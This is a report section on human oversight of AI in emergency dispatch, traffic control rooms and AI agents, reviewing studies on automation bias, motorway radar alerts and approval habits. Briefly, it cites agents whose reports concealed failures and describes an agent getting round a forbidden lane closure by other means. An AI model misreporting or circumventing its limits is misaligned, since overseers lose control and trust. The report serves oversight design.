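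Experiments in medical imaging support the same conclusion. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience alone is therefore unlikely to protect dispatchers from following bad advice.

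The effect was smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points, and wrong feedback reduced it by 4.8 points, or 9.6 among students. Participants gave an initial diagnosis before seeing any feedback, which may have made them harder to mislead, but the two experiments also used different tasks.

A dispatch service could adapt the design of *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on time-critical medical decisions. Participants heard case information in a voiceover while it appeared on a screen. Each received nine correct recommendations and three wrong ones. The researchers put the wrong ones where the right decision was borderline, to make the mistakes realistic. A dispatch version should also include obvious mistakes, because a supervisor can most fairly be expected to catch those.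 *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), from Ohio State University, likewise calls for tests that cover good, mediocre and poor performance by the AI.

### Too much trust or too little

Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act singles out over-reliance, but the researchers in both trials worry more about staff ignoring the software's advice. Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers need confidence in the software. Spangler and colleagues want to know how to build trust so that services can make full use of such tools.

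The evidence partly supports each side. On the estimate above, the Swedish staff followed wrong advice 202 times in 1,000 situations and rejected correct advice 115 times, so more of their mistakes involved over-reliance. But warning staff about over-reliance could easily make the results worse. If the warning led to more overrides, and the extra overrides were no better than the existing ones, staff would send more ambulances to the wrong patient. Persuading staff to always follow the advice would gain 3.9 points at most, and nobody would then catch any of the software's mistakes.

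Training should therefore aim to make overrides more accurate, whether they become more or less frequent. Dispatchers need to know which patients the software tends to misjudge and which they tend to misjudge themselves. In Sweden, the software was more likely than the dispatchers to prioritise patients with breathing difficulties, infections or fever, and elderly patients with general complaints. Examples from those groups, together with what the crews later found, would teach a dispatcher more than a general warning about automation bias.

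Which mistake is worse also depends on the system. With cardiac arrest alerts, rejecting correct advice is usually worse than accepting wrong advice. The reverse is usually true of software that suggests a less urgent response, because a patient who needs an ambulance may not get one.

Overall accuracy can hide how often a model underrates urgency. Lee and colleagues describe a model by Wang and colleagues that classified patients correctly in 60.8% of cases, compared with 47.6% for call-centre specialists. But it also rated patients as less urgent than they were slightly more often, in 8.1% of cases compared with 6.7%. A service that bought the more accurate model could increase the number of seriously ill people left waiting.

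The 11 model-building studies in the review tested their models only on data from the same source used to build them, and did not check whether the predicted risks matched the rates at which patients fell ill or needed help. A confidence colour based on such predictions could be misleading in a new city. A service should therefore check both the advice and the stated confidence against its own past calls before turning on the display.

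### Seattle's prompts, without a comparison group

Seattle's nurse-line prompts also suggest a less urgent response. Beekman reports that transfers to the nurse line rose by 32% after the prompts went live. A press release from Corti had put the increase at 50%.

The increase alone doesn't show whether the prompts helped. If dispatchers used to transfer 100 callers in a given period and now transfer 132, all of the extra 32 may have had minor problems, or several may have needed an ambulance. The fire department told Beekman that it had no measures to share of how the AI affected outcomes for callers. It is also hard to tell how much of the increase the prompts caused without comparing similar calls handled without them.

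The department had hoped that prompts would make dispatchers use the nurse line more consistently, but its medical director, Michael Sayre, said in 2025 that they had not. Perhaps some dispatchers follow most prompts and others ignore them. If so, a caller's chance of getting an ambulance still depends on who answers. The department could check by counting how often each dispatcher follows a prompt, but it should not use the figures to push everyone towards the highest rate.

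A wrong transfer can have serious consequences. The contractor that runs the nurse line doesn't have to meet the city's normal ambulance response times for transferred callers, and some of them may wait for hours. In 2022, before the prompts began, a retiree waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after a transfer and died without receiving care.

KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) reports that Fire Chief Harold Scoggins defended the prompts in September 2026 as a way to cope with rapidly rising demand. He also acknowledged a gap in tracking the calls. FireRescue1's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026) reports that city officials are now considering whether to track ambulance waits. That would be useful, but the department also needs to know what was wrong with the patients, because a transfer can be wrong even if the ambulance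 comes quickly, and a long wait may do no harm to somebody with a sprained ankle.

In 2019, a Seattle technology officer cautioned that AI could introduce bias based on accents, disabilities and race, according to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026). The officer recommended safeguards that included sharing details with the public, but The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) reports that little seems to have been done about them. Hildt notes that the Copenhagen software had limitations with callers who spoke with an accent or in dialect, so the concern about accents was realistic. If Seattle's software misunderstands such callers, a dispatcher may also have trouble understanding them and be more inclined to accept the software's prompt.

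Experts quoted by EMS1 want the department to suspend the prompts until it completes a public evaluation. The argument against a suspension is that more ambulances would go to minor cases while the service is already stretched. But the department can't say how many of the ambulance trips it now avoids would have been unnecessary.

Seattle could follow the example of Copenhagen's control group and evaluate the prompts while they are suspended. The software would keep running and record its prompts without showing them to dispatchers. Hospital and ambulance records would then show how many of the callers it flagged for transfer were seriously ill, and whether its mistakes were more common for some groups. If the results were good, the department could show the prompts on a random half of calls to see how dispatchers respond. Sayre said in 2025 that the department had validated the system and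 that the next step was to use it for more serious calls, but an increase in transfers is not enough evidence for that.

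## Evidence on monitoring, where the system acts and a person watches

An operator watching an AI signal controller may finish a whole shift without having to respond to anything, whereas a dispatcher who sees a prompt has to either act on it or ignore it. A manager can't tell by looking whether the operator is checking the cameras or has stopped paying attention, and the difference has no effect until the controller fails.

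Experiments on this kind of supervision go back decades, but most tested students on simulated equipment. The most detailed official figures from road control rooms come from England, where control rooms use radar to detect broken-down vehicles on motorways without a hard shoulder. Even these figures describe the radar much better than they describe the people who respond to it.

### How watching fails

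Monitoring is hard to sustain partly because faults are rare. Suppose a city's signal controller develops a dangerous fault four times a year, at random times. An operator who works 40 of the week's 168 hours will be on duty for about one of them. For the rest of the year, the operator checks the cameras, finds nothing, and learns, correctly, that checking is rarely useful.

The half-hour limit that Bainbridge cites concerns people watching a source where very little happens, but control room staff usually also have other work that draws their attention away. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, concludes that complacency occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. For example, an operator will answer a ringing phone instead of watching a signal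 controller that is working. Employers who give monitoring staff a second job therefore make complacency more likely, even among conscientious staff.

The display can also hide the fault. If a failed detector reports no traffic, the operator's map looks the same as it would with an empty road, and only comparing it with the camera picture would reveal the difference. Starke (2017), an eye-tracking case study of road traffic control, notes that earlier research found control room staff using the available visual sources inconsistently. Staff may therefore miss the fault even when the camera picture is on the wall, because they may not be looking at it.

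An operator who does notice may still not know enough to act, which is Bainbridge's problem of the sudden takeover. Researchers call the knowledge they need situation awareness. For a district's signals, it includes which junctions are already congested, what the controller has changed in the past ten minutes and where the ambulances are heading. People who have been making the decisions themselves pick it up as they work.

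To deal with a fault, a supervisor has to look in time, recognise the fault and know what to do. If the chance of success at each step is 80%, the chance of dealing with the fault is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Training that ensured the supervisor knew what to do would raise this to only 64%.

### More automation, worse recovery

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In signal control, these would be counting cars, recognising a queue, deciding on a longer green and switching the lights. The researchers treated a system as more automated if it did more of the work within a stage or took over a later stage.

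Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1. A positive correlation means the outcome rose with the degree of automation.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and the person took over | 9 | −0.34 |
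| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was thus associated with better routine work and worse recovery. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance. These correlations show the direction and consistency of an effect but not its size, so −0.34 doesn't mean people performed 34% worse. Five of the nine experiments on recovery found that more automation made it worse.

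The trade-off looked much stronger in six experiments where the more automated system chose the action instead of only analysing information, with correlations of +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for recovery. A plausible explanation is that people who choose the actions stay aware of the situation. But judging by the individual results, the −0.90 seems to come from only two experiments, too few to base a design rule on.

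If the pattern holds, a system that alerts operators and leaves the response to them is easier to supervise than a controller like San Anselmo's, which chooses and applies the signal timing. Timing signals by hand isn't an alternative, since no control room has enough people to do it. But a city that buys such a controller should expect its operators to take over badly the first time, and its safety case shouldn't depend on a smooth handover.

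Only three of the 18 experiments used experts, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. The trade-off did not look different for them, and it did not depend on how many other tasks participants had. The finding about other tasks fits poorly with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which makes competing tasks a condition for complacency. But with so few experiments, an effect of either factor could have been missed. None of the experiments let participants experience failures during training, so operators whose training includes failures could recover better.

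### Do the laboratory results carry over?

Jamieson and Skraaning consider the meta-analysis's selection criteria reasonable but doubt that such data can predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. They would rather derive design principles from accumulated research in complex settings.

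Laboratory findings about harm may not carry over to a traffic control room, where the telephones, police liaison and hundreds of cameras make the work very different from a task at a student's desk. Findings about remedies may not carry over either, so the road authority has to measure both for itself.

Research on partly automated cars, where the system does some of the driving while the driver has to keep watching, is closer to traffic but inconclusive. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the findings before its own meta-analysis as mixed. Some studies found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same level as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on, but that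 result was not consistent either.

Drivers probably also find it easier to stay attentive than control room operators do, because they watch one vehicle, see the road directly and could be hurt if they miss something. An operator who watches 200 junctions on screens has none of these advantages, so a study that finds no drop in drivers' attention is weak evidence about operators.

### What researchers know about traffic control rooms

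In *Response Current Practices*, a report for European road authorities, James, Sharpe and Cornwell (2021) looked for research on how control rooms respond to stopped vehicles. They found plenty on detection technology but called the research on the human side "highly limited". Broader search terms turned up nothing more. They suggest that commercial sensitivity and security may keep such studies from being done or published.

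Researchers interviewed road authorities in Austria, England, the Netherlands and Scotland. Pandemic restrictions prevented them from watching operators at work, so they had to rely on interviews, and people don't reliably report their own lapses of attention. The interviews at one English control centre produced no evidence that staff departed from the set process. A year later, monitoring data from across England showed that operators missed a response deadline for almost a third of alerts.

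James and colleagues report that, in an earlier English trial of the radar, operators' impressions of how many stopped vehicles it detected differed from the recorded rate. Supervisors who misjudge a system's reliability will also misjudge how closely to watch it, and the researchers identified the mismatch as a possible training need.

There appear to be no published figures on how often traffic operators override adaptive signals, miss their faults or switch them off. A city could start collecting these figures cheaply by logging every manual change and every fault that the public reported first. The fault records would be more useful, because they would show what operators had missed.

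Operators in England can partly switch off the radar system by suppressing alerts from a section of carriageway. This makes sense if, for example, a roadside object keeps triggering false alarms. But if a car breaks down there the next day while the suppression is still in place, the radar will produce no alert, and the operator on the next shift may not know that alerts are suppressed. Suppressions should expire automatically, and the map should show them for as long as they last.

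False alarms don't always make operators perform worse. In traffic control simulator experiments, people did better with an incident detection system that caught many incidents quickly, even though its false alarm rate was fairly high. Operators may well accept extra checks in exchange for early warning. But simulator sessions are short, and in real use distrust can build up over months.

### Radar on England's motorways

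Some English motorways permanently use the former hard shoulder as a traffic lane. Drivers who break down are supposed to reach an emergency area, but some have to stop in a lane with moving traffic. National Highways, which runs these roads, has installed radar to detect stopped vehicles.

When the radar detects a stopped vehicle, the system automatically displays "Report of obstruction" on signs upstream and alerts an operator in a regional control room. The operator finds the vehicle on camera, classifies the alert, and can then close the lane with a red X and send a traffic officer. The operator is on the loop for the warning sign, which comes on without approval, and in the loop for the lane closure.

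The Office of Rail and Road, which monitors National Highways, has published test results since 2022. For each motorway section, or scheme, reviewers compare 24 hours of radar alerts with camera recordings.

| | Requirement | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicles detected | at least 80% | 67.5% | 89% | 86% | 85% |
| Alerts that were false | under 15% | 74.8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |
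| Average time to alert | at most 20 seconds | 47.6 seconds | 12.2 seconds | 12.9 seconds | 16.2 seconds |
| Schemes tested | | 17 | 21 | 12 | 25 |

In 2022, three alerts in four were false. The Office of Rail and Road's *First Annual Assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* warned that false alerts added to operators' workload, could reduce their confidence in the system and might lead them to miss real alerts. National Highways required operators to classify 95% of alerts within 90 seconds, but from April to August 2022 they classified fewer than 70% in that time.

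The operators' workload and equipment help explain this, so it would be unfair to blame inattention. Short incidents could produce hundreds of alerts at once and overwhelm the operators. In the West Midlands, operators had two camera systems at the same desk, and the newer one was slow to pan and zoom. They also complained about how long camera repairs took. Part of the high false alarm rate came from vehicles that had stopped but needed no help, such as those in a queue. Operators take as long to check these alerts as those where there is no vehicle.

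The Office of Rail and Road considered the slow classification less critical than the radar's performance because it did not directly affect the safety benefits. That is partly right, since the warning sign comes on automatically. But the sign only warns drivers of a reported obstruction, and an operator has to close the lane. If 1,200 vehicles an hour use that lane, 30 will reach the stopped car within 90 seconds. The signs were also available only 89.8% of the time, on average, during those five months.

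### How much did the false alerts fall?

National Highways changed the software in the first half of 2023, partly to filter out repeated alerts from vehicles in queues. The measured false alert rate then fell from 74.8% to 6%, but the company also changed its test method that year, so the two figures aren't comparable.

Under the new method, reviewers exclude any alert they can't fully verify from the recordings, for example because the camera was pointing the other way when the vehicle stopped. According to the Office of Rail and Road's *Second annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network*, this excluded 3,286 of 3,850 alerts, or 85%. The results for detection and alert times are based on the remaining 564, of which only 112 came from live lanes.

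The regulator asked for proof that the software had caused the improvement. National Highways compared results from before and after the change at three schemes, and all three measures improved under both the old method and the new one. Regulator staff also visited a control room and saw far fewer false alerts than on a similar visit in 2022. The improvement is therefore real, but the published figures don't show exactly how large it was.

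The excluded alerts show that it can be hard for operators to check whether an alert was correct. On the M20 motorway, more than half of the verified stops lasted less than 135 seconds. By the time an operator has turned a camera to the spot, the vehicle may have left, and the operator can't tell whether it was ever there. Some correct alerts will therefore look false, and operators may come to trust the radar less than they should. If a camera was already pointing at the spot, replaying the minute before the alert would show them what happened.

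### The stops that produce no alert

The Office of Rail and Road's *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026) reports that in 2025 reviewers found 926 stopped vehicles in the recordings from all 25 schemes. The radar detected 786 of them, and 95% of its alerts were correct. These are good results, and operators have less reason to ignore alerts than they did when three in four were false. But this accuracy creates a different risk, because it gives operators a reason to assume that no alert means no stopped vehicle.

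The radar missed 140 vehicles in those tests, which covered one day per scheme. In 2023, between 13% and 20% of stops were in live lanes, depending on the data source, and the radar detected the same share of vehicles there as in emergency areas. If both were still true in 2025, about 18 to 28 of the missed vehicles were in live lanes. The real number is probably higher, because reviewers can count only the stops that a camera recorded.

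Operators have to learn about these stopped vehicles in some other way, such as a call from the public or the police. Separate detectors can detect slowing traffic, but a single stopped car on a nearly empty motorway at night may not slow any traffic before a collision. The original risk analysis for these roads had identified off-peak hours as the time when stopped vehicles would add most to the danger. One English control centre that James and colleagues studied had 9 to 12 operators during the day and 5 at night.

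Some alerts also come late, which the average alert time does not show. In 2025, 88% of the stopped vehicles that the radar detected produced an alert within 20 seconds. When missed vehicles are included, only about three-quarters of all stops led to an alert within 20 seconds, although the system met its national targets for detection and average alert time.

Results also vary by location. Six of the 25 schemes missed the detection target, and one section of the M1 missed it for the third year running, with 76% of 29 stops detected. Two more detections would have lifted that section above 80%, so one day's test is weak evidence about any single scheme, but missing the target three years in a row is stronger evidence of a problem. That section's operators should know about its record, because the national average of 85% would give them too much confidence in the system.

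Sometimes the equipment is off. Between January and April 2025, National Highways switched off up to 14% of the technology on these motorways because of roadworks, and it recorded 280 power and system outages over the year. It has responded to outages with lower speed limits, lane closures or extra patrols, depending on the case. The operator's map should also mark the affected sections, so that operators don't assume a road is clear when its radar is off.

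The tests give National Highways the radar's average alert time to a tenth of a second, but they don't measure how long an operator then takes to close the lane. The control centres already log staff actions, so the company could calculate the time from each alert to the red X and publish it by hour of day. A rise towards the end of a night shift would be the first real evidence about attention in these control rooms.

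### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Better alarms have the strongest support in evidence from real roads. As National Highways reduced false and duplicate alerts, the share that operators classified within 90 seconds rose from 67.7% in April 2022 to 70.2% in August. This small gain came before the main software changes. Recommendations from the English radar trial also included automatically turning the nearest camera to the site of an alert and giving these alerts priority over the control room's regular alarm, which annoyed operators.

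However, alarms can draw attention to the wrong place. In an experiment with 115 professional airport security screeners, participants missed more knives when an explosives detector highlighted another part of the X-ray image. Similarly, a traffic operator dealing with a false alert at one junction could overlook a real fault at the next. But alerts can also reduce unnecessary human intervention, as *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* reports of a visual alert in an automated vehicle.

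Displays that show what the automation is doing, and why, might help supervisors keep track of the situation. According to NASA lecture slides, this transparency could improve people's response to failures without losing the benefits of automation. The 2014 meta-analysis found no effect of display design, but it included so few experiments that it could easily have missed one. Showing when each detector last registered a vehicle would cost little, so a city can reasonably try it before the research is settled.

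The half-hour limit on attention is a reason to rotate operators, though none of the road research described here tested rotation. But an operator who changes desks every 30 minutes and needs ten minutes to catch up is properly informed for only two-thirds of the time. It would be better to have the same operator alternate between watching and active work on the same part of the network, so that they stay informed about the traffic.

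Occasional manual control, one of Bainbridge's remedies, would give operators that kind of active work. Deciding when to hand over control is the difficult part. A fixed trigger, such as the start of a football match, is easy to plan but could come when the operator is already overloaded. A city could start with one junction in a quiet hour, then use simulated failures to compare how well operators take over with and without this practice.

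Attention monitoring can show whether an operator is at the desk, awake and facing the screen, but not whether they understand what they see. An operator who stares at a map without noticing a failed detector on it would pass. If managers use the recordings to discipline staff, staff will learn to look attentive. Managers would do better to use the monitoring to prompt a break or a change of task when an operator has gone a long time without acting.

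Adding a second operator helps less if both watch the same display, because a fault that the display hides from one is also hidden from the other. Two operators who each miss 30% of faults would both miss only 9% if their misses were independent, but with a shared display the figure will be higher. Each may also assume that the other is watching. One recommendation from the English trial was to give someone the specific job of responding to radar alerts. A colleague could then check the places that produce no alerts, such as sections where the radar is off or has performed poorly.

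The test-grading workshops by Faas and colleagues suggest the same. Participants were more positive about looking for errors where they knew the AI was weak, and about making sure borderline cases were graded fairly, than about checking every answer. They also wanted contact with other overseers. The researchers did not measure whether these approaches caught more errors. The equivalent for a signal operator would be a short list, for each shift, of the cameras facing low sun, the detectors with recent faults and the junctions next to roadworks.

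## Supervising AI agents by approvals, plans and limits

A signal controller makes the same kind of decision all day, so an operator can learn to recognise its mistakes. An AI agent takes many different actions in a row, and most of them depend on an earlier conclusion. Suppose a lorry hits a car on the eastbound side of a motorway. The agent reads the first report, finds the place on the map, changes the warning signs, retimes the signals on a diversion route and requests crews. If it puts the crash on the westbound side, nearly every later step will be wrong, but the steps will be consistent with one another, so an operator who only checks that the signs match the diversion will miss the error.

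Unrelated mistakes also add up. If responding to a crash takes 24 steps and the agent has an independent 98% chance of getting each one right, it gets all of them right in only about 62% of crashes (0.98²⁴).

According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), an overseer would have to follow a long record of an agent's work, including its reasoning, the tools it picks, its changes of plan and its exchanges with other components. Agents produce this record faster than anyone can read it. An agent's own report is shorter, but the paper cites research in which such reports concealed failures.

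A single approval can also cover actions that the supervisor never sees. In a programming example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an agent asks to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. The motorway equivalent would be a request to "activate response plan 17", which might change a dozen signs and eight sets of signals. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports the paper analyses. In 80 of them users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request gave them too little information (a few reports had both problems).

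### One crash, three designs

Suppose the response consists of 12 sign changes, eight signal changes and four requests for crews. The control room could have the operator approve each action. At 15 seconds per approval, the last action starts six minutes after the first request. The operator sees every change before it happens, but only one at a time, so it is hard to notice that eight reasonable signal changes will together send the diverted traffic past a hospital entrance.

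The operator could instead approve a one-page plan giving the location, the diversion and the crews. The plan might take 90 seconds to check, and it shows how the steps fit together. It can't show whether the agent then carries them out properly, which supervisors tend to forget. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, cited by Mitchell and colleagues, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

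The third design sets limits in advance. The agent acts freely within them and hands everything else to the operator. It might be allowed to switch on warning signs, lengthen a green light by up to 15 seconds and request one recovery truck, but have to ask before closing a lane. Limits take up no time during the crash, and if separate software enforces them, they work equally well at any hour.

| What goes wrong | Approve each action | Approve the plan | Act within limits |
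|---|---|---|---|
| The agent puts the crash on the wrong carriageway | Caught if the operator compares the first sign with the camera | Caught if the plan gives the location and the operator checks it | Missed, unless the limits require a second source for the location |
| The agent never requests an ambulance | Missed, because there is nothing to approve | Caught if the operator notices the gap | Missed, unless the limits include required steps |
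| The agent changes the wrong sign while following a good plan | Caught if the operator reads the sign's number | Missed | Caught only if that sign is off limits |
| The agent shortens a pedestrian phase to clear a queue | Caught if the operator notices | Caught if the plan is that detailed | Caught, if the limits set a minimum |
| A second crash blocks the diversion | Caught at the next request, if the operator knows about it | Missed, unless the approval expires | Caught only if the agent recognises an exception |

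Limits on actions don't stop the agent from switching on warning signs on the wrong carriageway, because it is allowed to use the signs on either side. It would help more to leave the agent free to act only when radar or a camera confirms the location in the report.

An agent can also stay within its permissions and still do more than anyone wanted. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another route when a user refuses a request, which is often useful. But an agent that is not allowed to close a lane could get much the same result by setting a very low speed limit and holding traffic on the slip roads. So the limits should also cover effects, such as how much delay the agent may cause before it has to ask for approval.

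A control room can combine these designs. The agent could switch on warning signs immediately, since a needless warning does little harm, then present a plan for the diversion and wait for approval. Closing the whole motorway would need separate approval. The operator would make two or three decisions instead of 24 and have time to think about each.

### What people do with approval requests

Most of the evidence on approval habits comes from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests to take single actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

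Users who approve 97% of requests may still be reviewing them carefully, because most requests are probably harmless. If three in 100 deserved refusal and users refused exactly those, the approval rate would be 97%. Users may also have rejected plans because they wanted something else, not because the plans were faulty. Still, the contrast suggests that people engage more with a plan than with repeated requests to run commands.

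Anthropic also measured carelessness directly in an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one request changed into a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. At 24 requests per crash, a motorway operator would pass 50 requests during the third crash of a shift.

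The company's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same dangerous commands (89.0%), including 800 that testers had approved. Human approval added almost nothing to this, because testers blocked only six commands that auto mode had allowed. Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%) and missed 110.

Anthropic sells the product and used these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were working in a practice environment rather than on their own projects, and an operator watching a live motorway has more reason to read a request. Still, the 13.6% figure would have to improve greatly before approval of every action became a dependable safeguard.

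Auto mode limits what the agent can do and has a rule for handing decisions back to the user. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user about each action. The user must then step in just when the agent is in trouble, and may have approved nothing for an hour, which is Bainbridge's problem of the sudden takeover. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (systems in live use), which would surely include motorway signs.

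Knowing the risks of AI agents doesn't seem to make people supervise them more carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without looking closely. The share was 70% among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, and 43% among the rest. For six of the seven types, the 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems approved actions without close review more often than the others did. These developers may simply use agents more, although the gap between those who had heard of problems and those who hadn't remained after the researchers adjusted for experience and frequency of use.

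Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without checking it, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. A road authority shouldn't assume that an operator who writes thorough incident reports also reads every request.

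The survey offers some support for approving plans. Developers mostly stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% cited a risky command. A plan can reveal a misunderstanding before the agent acts. However, the developers were reporting their own habits, and the sample wasn't representative.

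The information in an approval request also matters. For four of the seven types of action, developers who inspected a before-and-after comparison of the code were less likely to approve the action without close review. Yet *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. A traffic agent's request should show the current and proposed signs side by side on a map, with the crash marked.

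### Finding the mistake in finished work

Supervisors who don't approve each step have to judge the result, and two 2026 papers measured how well people do that. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave each of 36 people with at least basic programming skills six small tasks and an agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had a fault that an automatic check reported, and in the remaining two it had a fault that the check missed.

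Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required check, but in 23 cases the extra work was too general to help, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its own code. One task involved a billing program that ignored refunds. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the balance should have been zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognise it.

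In traffic control, a general check would confirm that all 12 signs came on, while a useful check would confirm that the nearest sign faces the drivers approaching the crash. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. An operator can't spend an extra five minutes on a live crash, so someone has to work out the two or three most revealing checks beforehand and put them on the screen.

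Programming skill helped people fix the hidden faults. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If the same holds in a control room, knowing the road network matters more for a supervisor than experience with AI agents.

A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after a reported one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between, though that group had only six people. The success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their results. Practice may explain part of that rise, but showing operators what they missed takes so little effort that it is worth trying anyway.

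Better displays have so far raised users' confidence more than their accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using an agent that browses the web. In the first, participants had the agent work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The agent had guessed the youth price in six of them, and only three of those participants noticed.

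In the second study, participants judged finished answers using different summaries. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, they recognised 39% of wrong answers. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognised 65%. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between summaries. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible-looking sequence of steps seems to reassure people even when one of the steps failed.

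The researchers then built a display around the list, with links to the evidence, and compared it with the original display. Participants made 48 judgements with each, and got 37 right with the new display and 35 with the old. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. They caught errors faster with the new one, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they missed an error with it, they were more confident in their judgement, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

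The ticks on the new display probably contributed. The researchers marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's record listed it as met, even if the record was wrong. A control room could easily repeat this mistake by showing a green tick next to "location confirmed" based only on the agent's own record. The tick should depend on a source that the agent doesn't control, such as the radar.

### Do agents push people out of the loop?

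Mitchell and colleagues argue that these failures are part of a process that gets worse with time, in which "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents choose their own sequences of actions, so developers can't test every sequence in advance and somebody has to supervise the agent while it works. That person has to remember the goal, the plan and the current state while answering a stream of requests. Over time, the supervisor pays less attention, starts approving requests by reflex and, as Bainbridge warned, loses skills that go unused.

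The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version of the agent. If tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, training would favour confident, oversimplified plans, which are harder to supervise.

The claim about attention is well supported, including by Anthropic's falling refusal rates. The evidence on lost skills is weaker because much of it comes from self-reports and from studies of chatbots rather than agents. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, but a control room can easily guard against it by forbidding its supplier to train on approvals that took only a second or two.

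Some usage data point the other way. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an analysis of millions of interactions in which experienced users let the agent act without approval more often but also interrupted it more often. They may have learned to save their attention for when it was needed. But a count of interruptions includes only the problems that users noticed, and participants in the programming experiment did not notice the hidden faults.

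The paper proposes about 20 remedies and tests none of them. The evidence for them, mostly from other work, is uneven.

| Remedy | Motorway version | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Form a view first | The operator marks the crash on a map before seeing the agent's plan | Reduces over-reliance in experiments with AI advice, though people like it less |
| Review related actions together | One screen shows all sign and signal changes | Fits the survey of developers, but that shows only a correlation |
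| Automated checks | Software rejects contradictory signs before the operator sees them | Blocked far more dangerous commands than people did, in the supplier's own test |
| Breaks and rotation | Operators change tasks during a shift | Comes from research on older automation |
| Planted errors | The agent sometimes proposes a wrong sign in an exercise | Good at revealing lapses, but less clearly a cure for them |
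| Watch for missing questions | A manager looks at whether operators ask for more information when more is at stake | New proposal, untested |
| Watch the agent's style | An analyst looks at whether its plans get easier to skim as operators tire | New proposal, untested |

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring the overseers is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data. They don't expect any single remedy to be enough. Automated checks are a sensible start for a control room because they don't depend on anyone's attention. Having operators mark the crash first would take only a few seconds and would target the early error that does the most damage.

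### Narrow limits in New Orleans

Emergency services already limit what AI can do on real calls. A single crash in New Orleans can produce many 911 calls, and the city's dispatchers handle more than a thousand emergency calls a day. *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (Tyler, 2026) describes a tool from Carbyne that answers a call only if all operators are busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash already reported.

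The tool asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, sends the caller back to the queue for a person. If the caller says "yes", the tool says that the service knows about the crash. It then tells callers to stay on the line if they were involved or have more to report, and says they may otherwise hang up. The service records every call.

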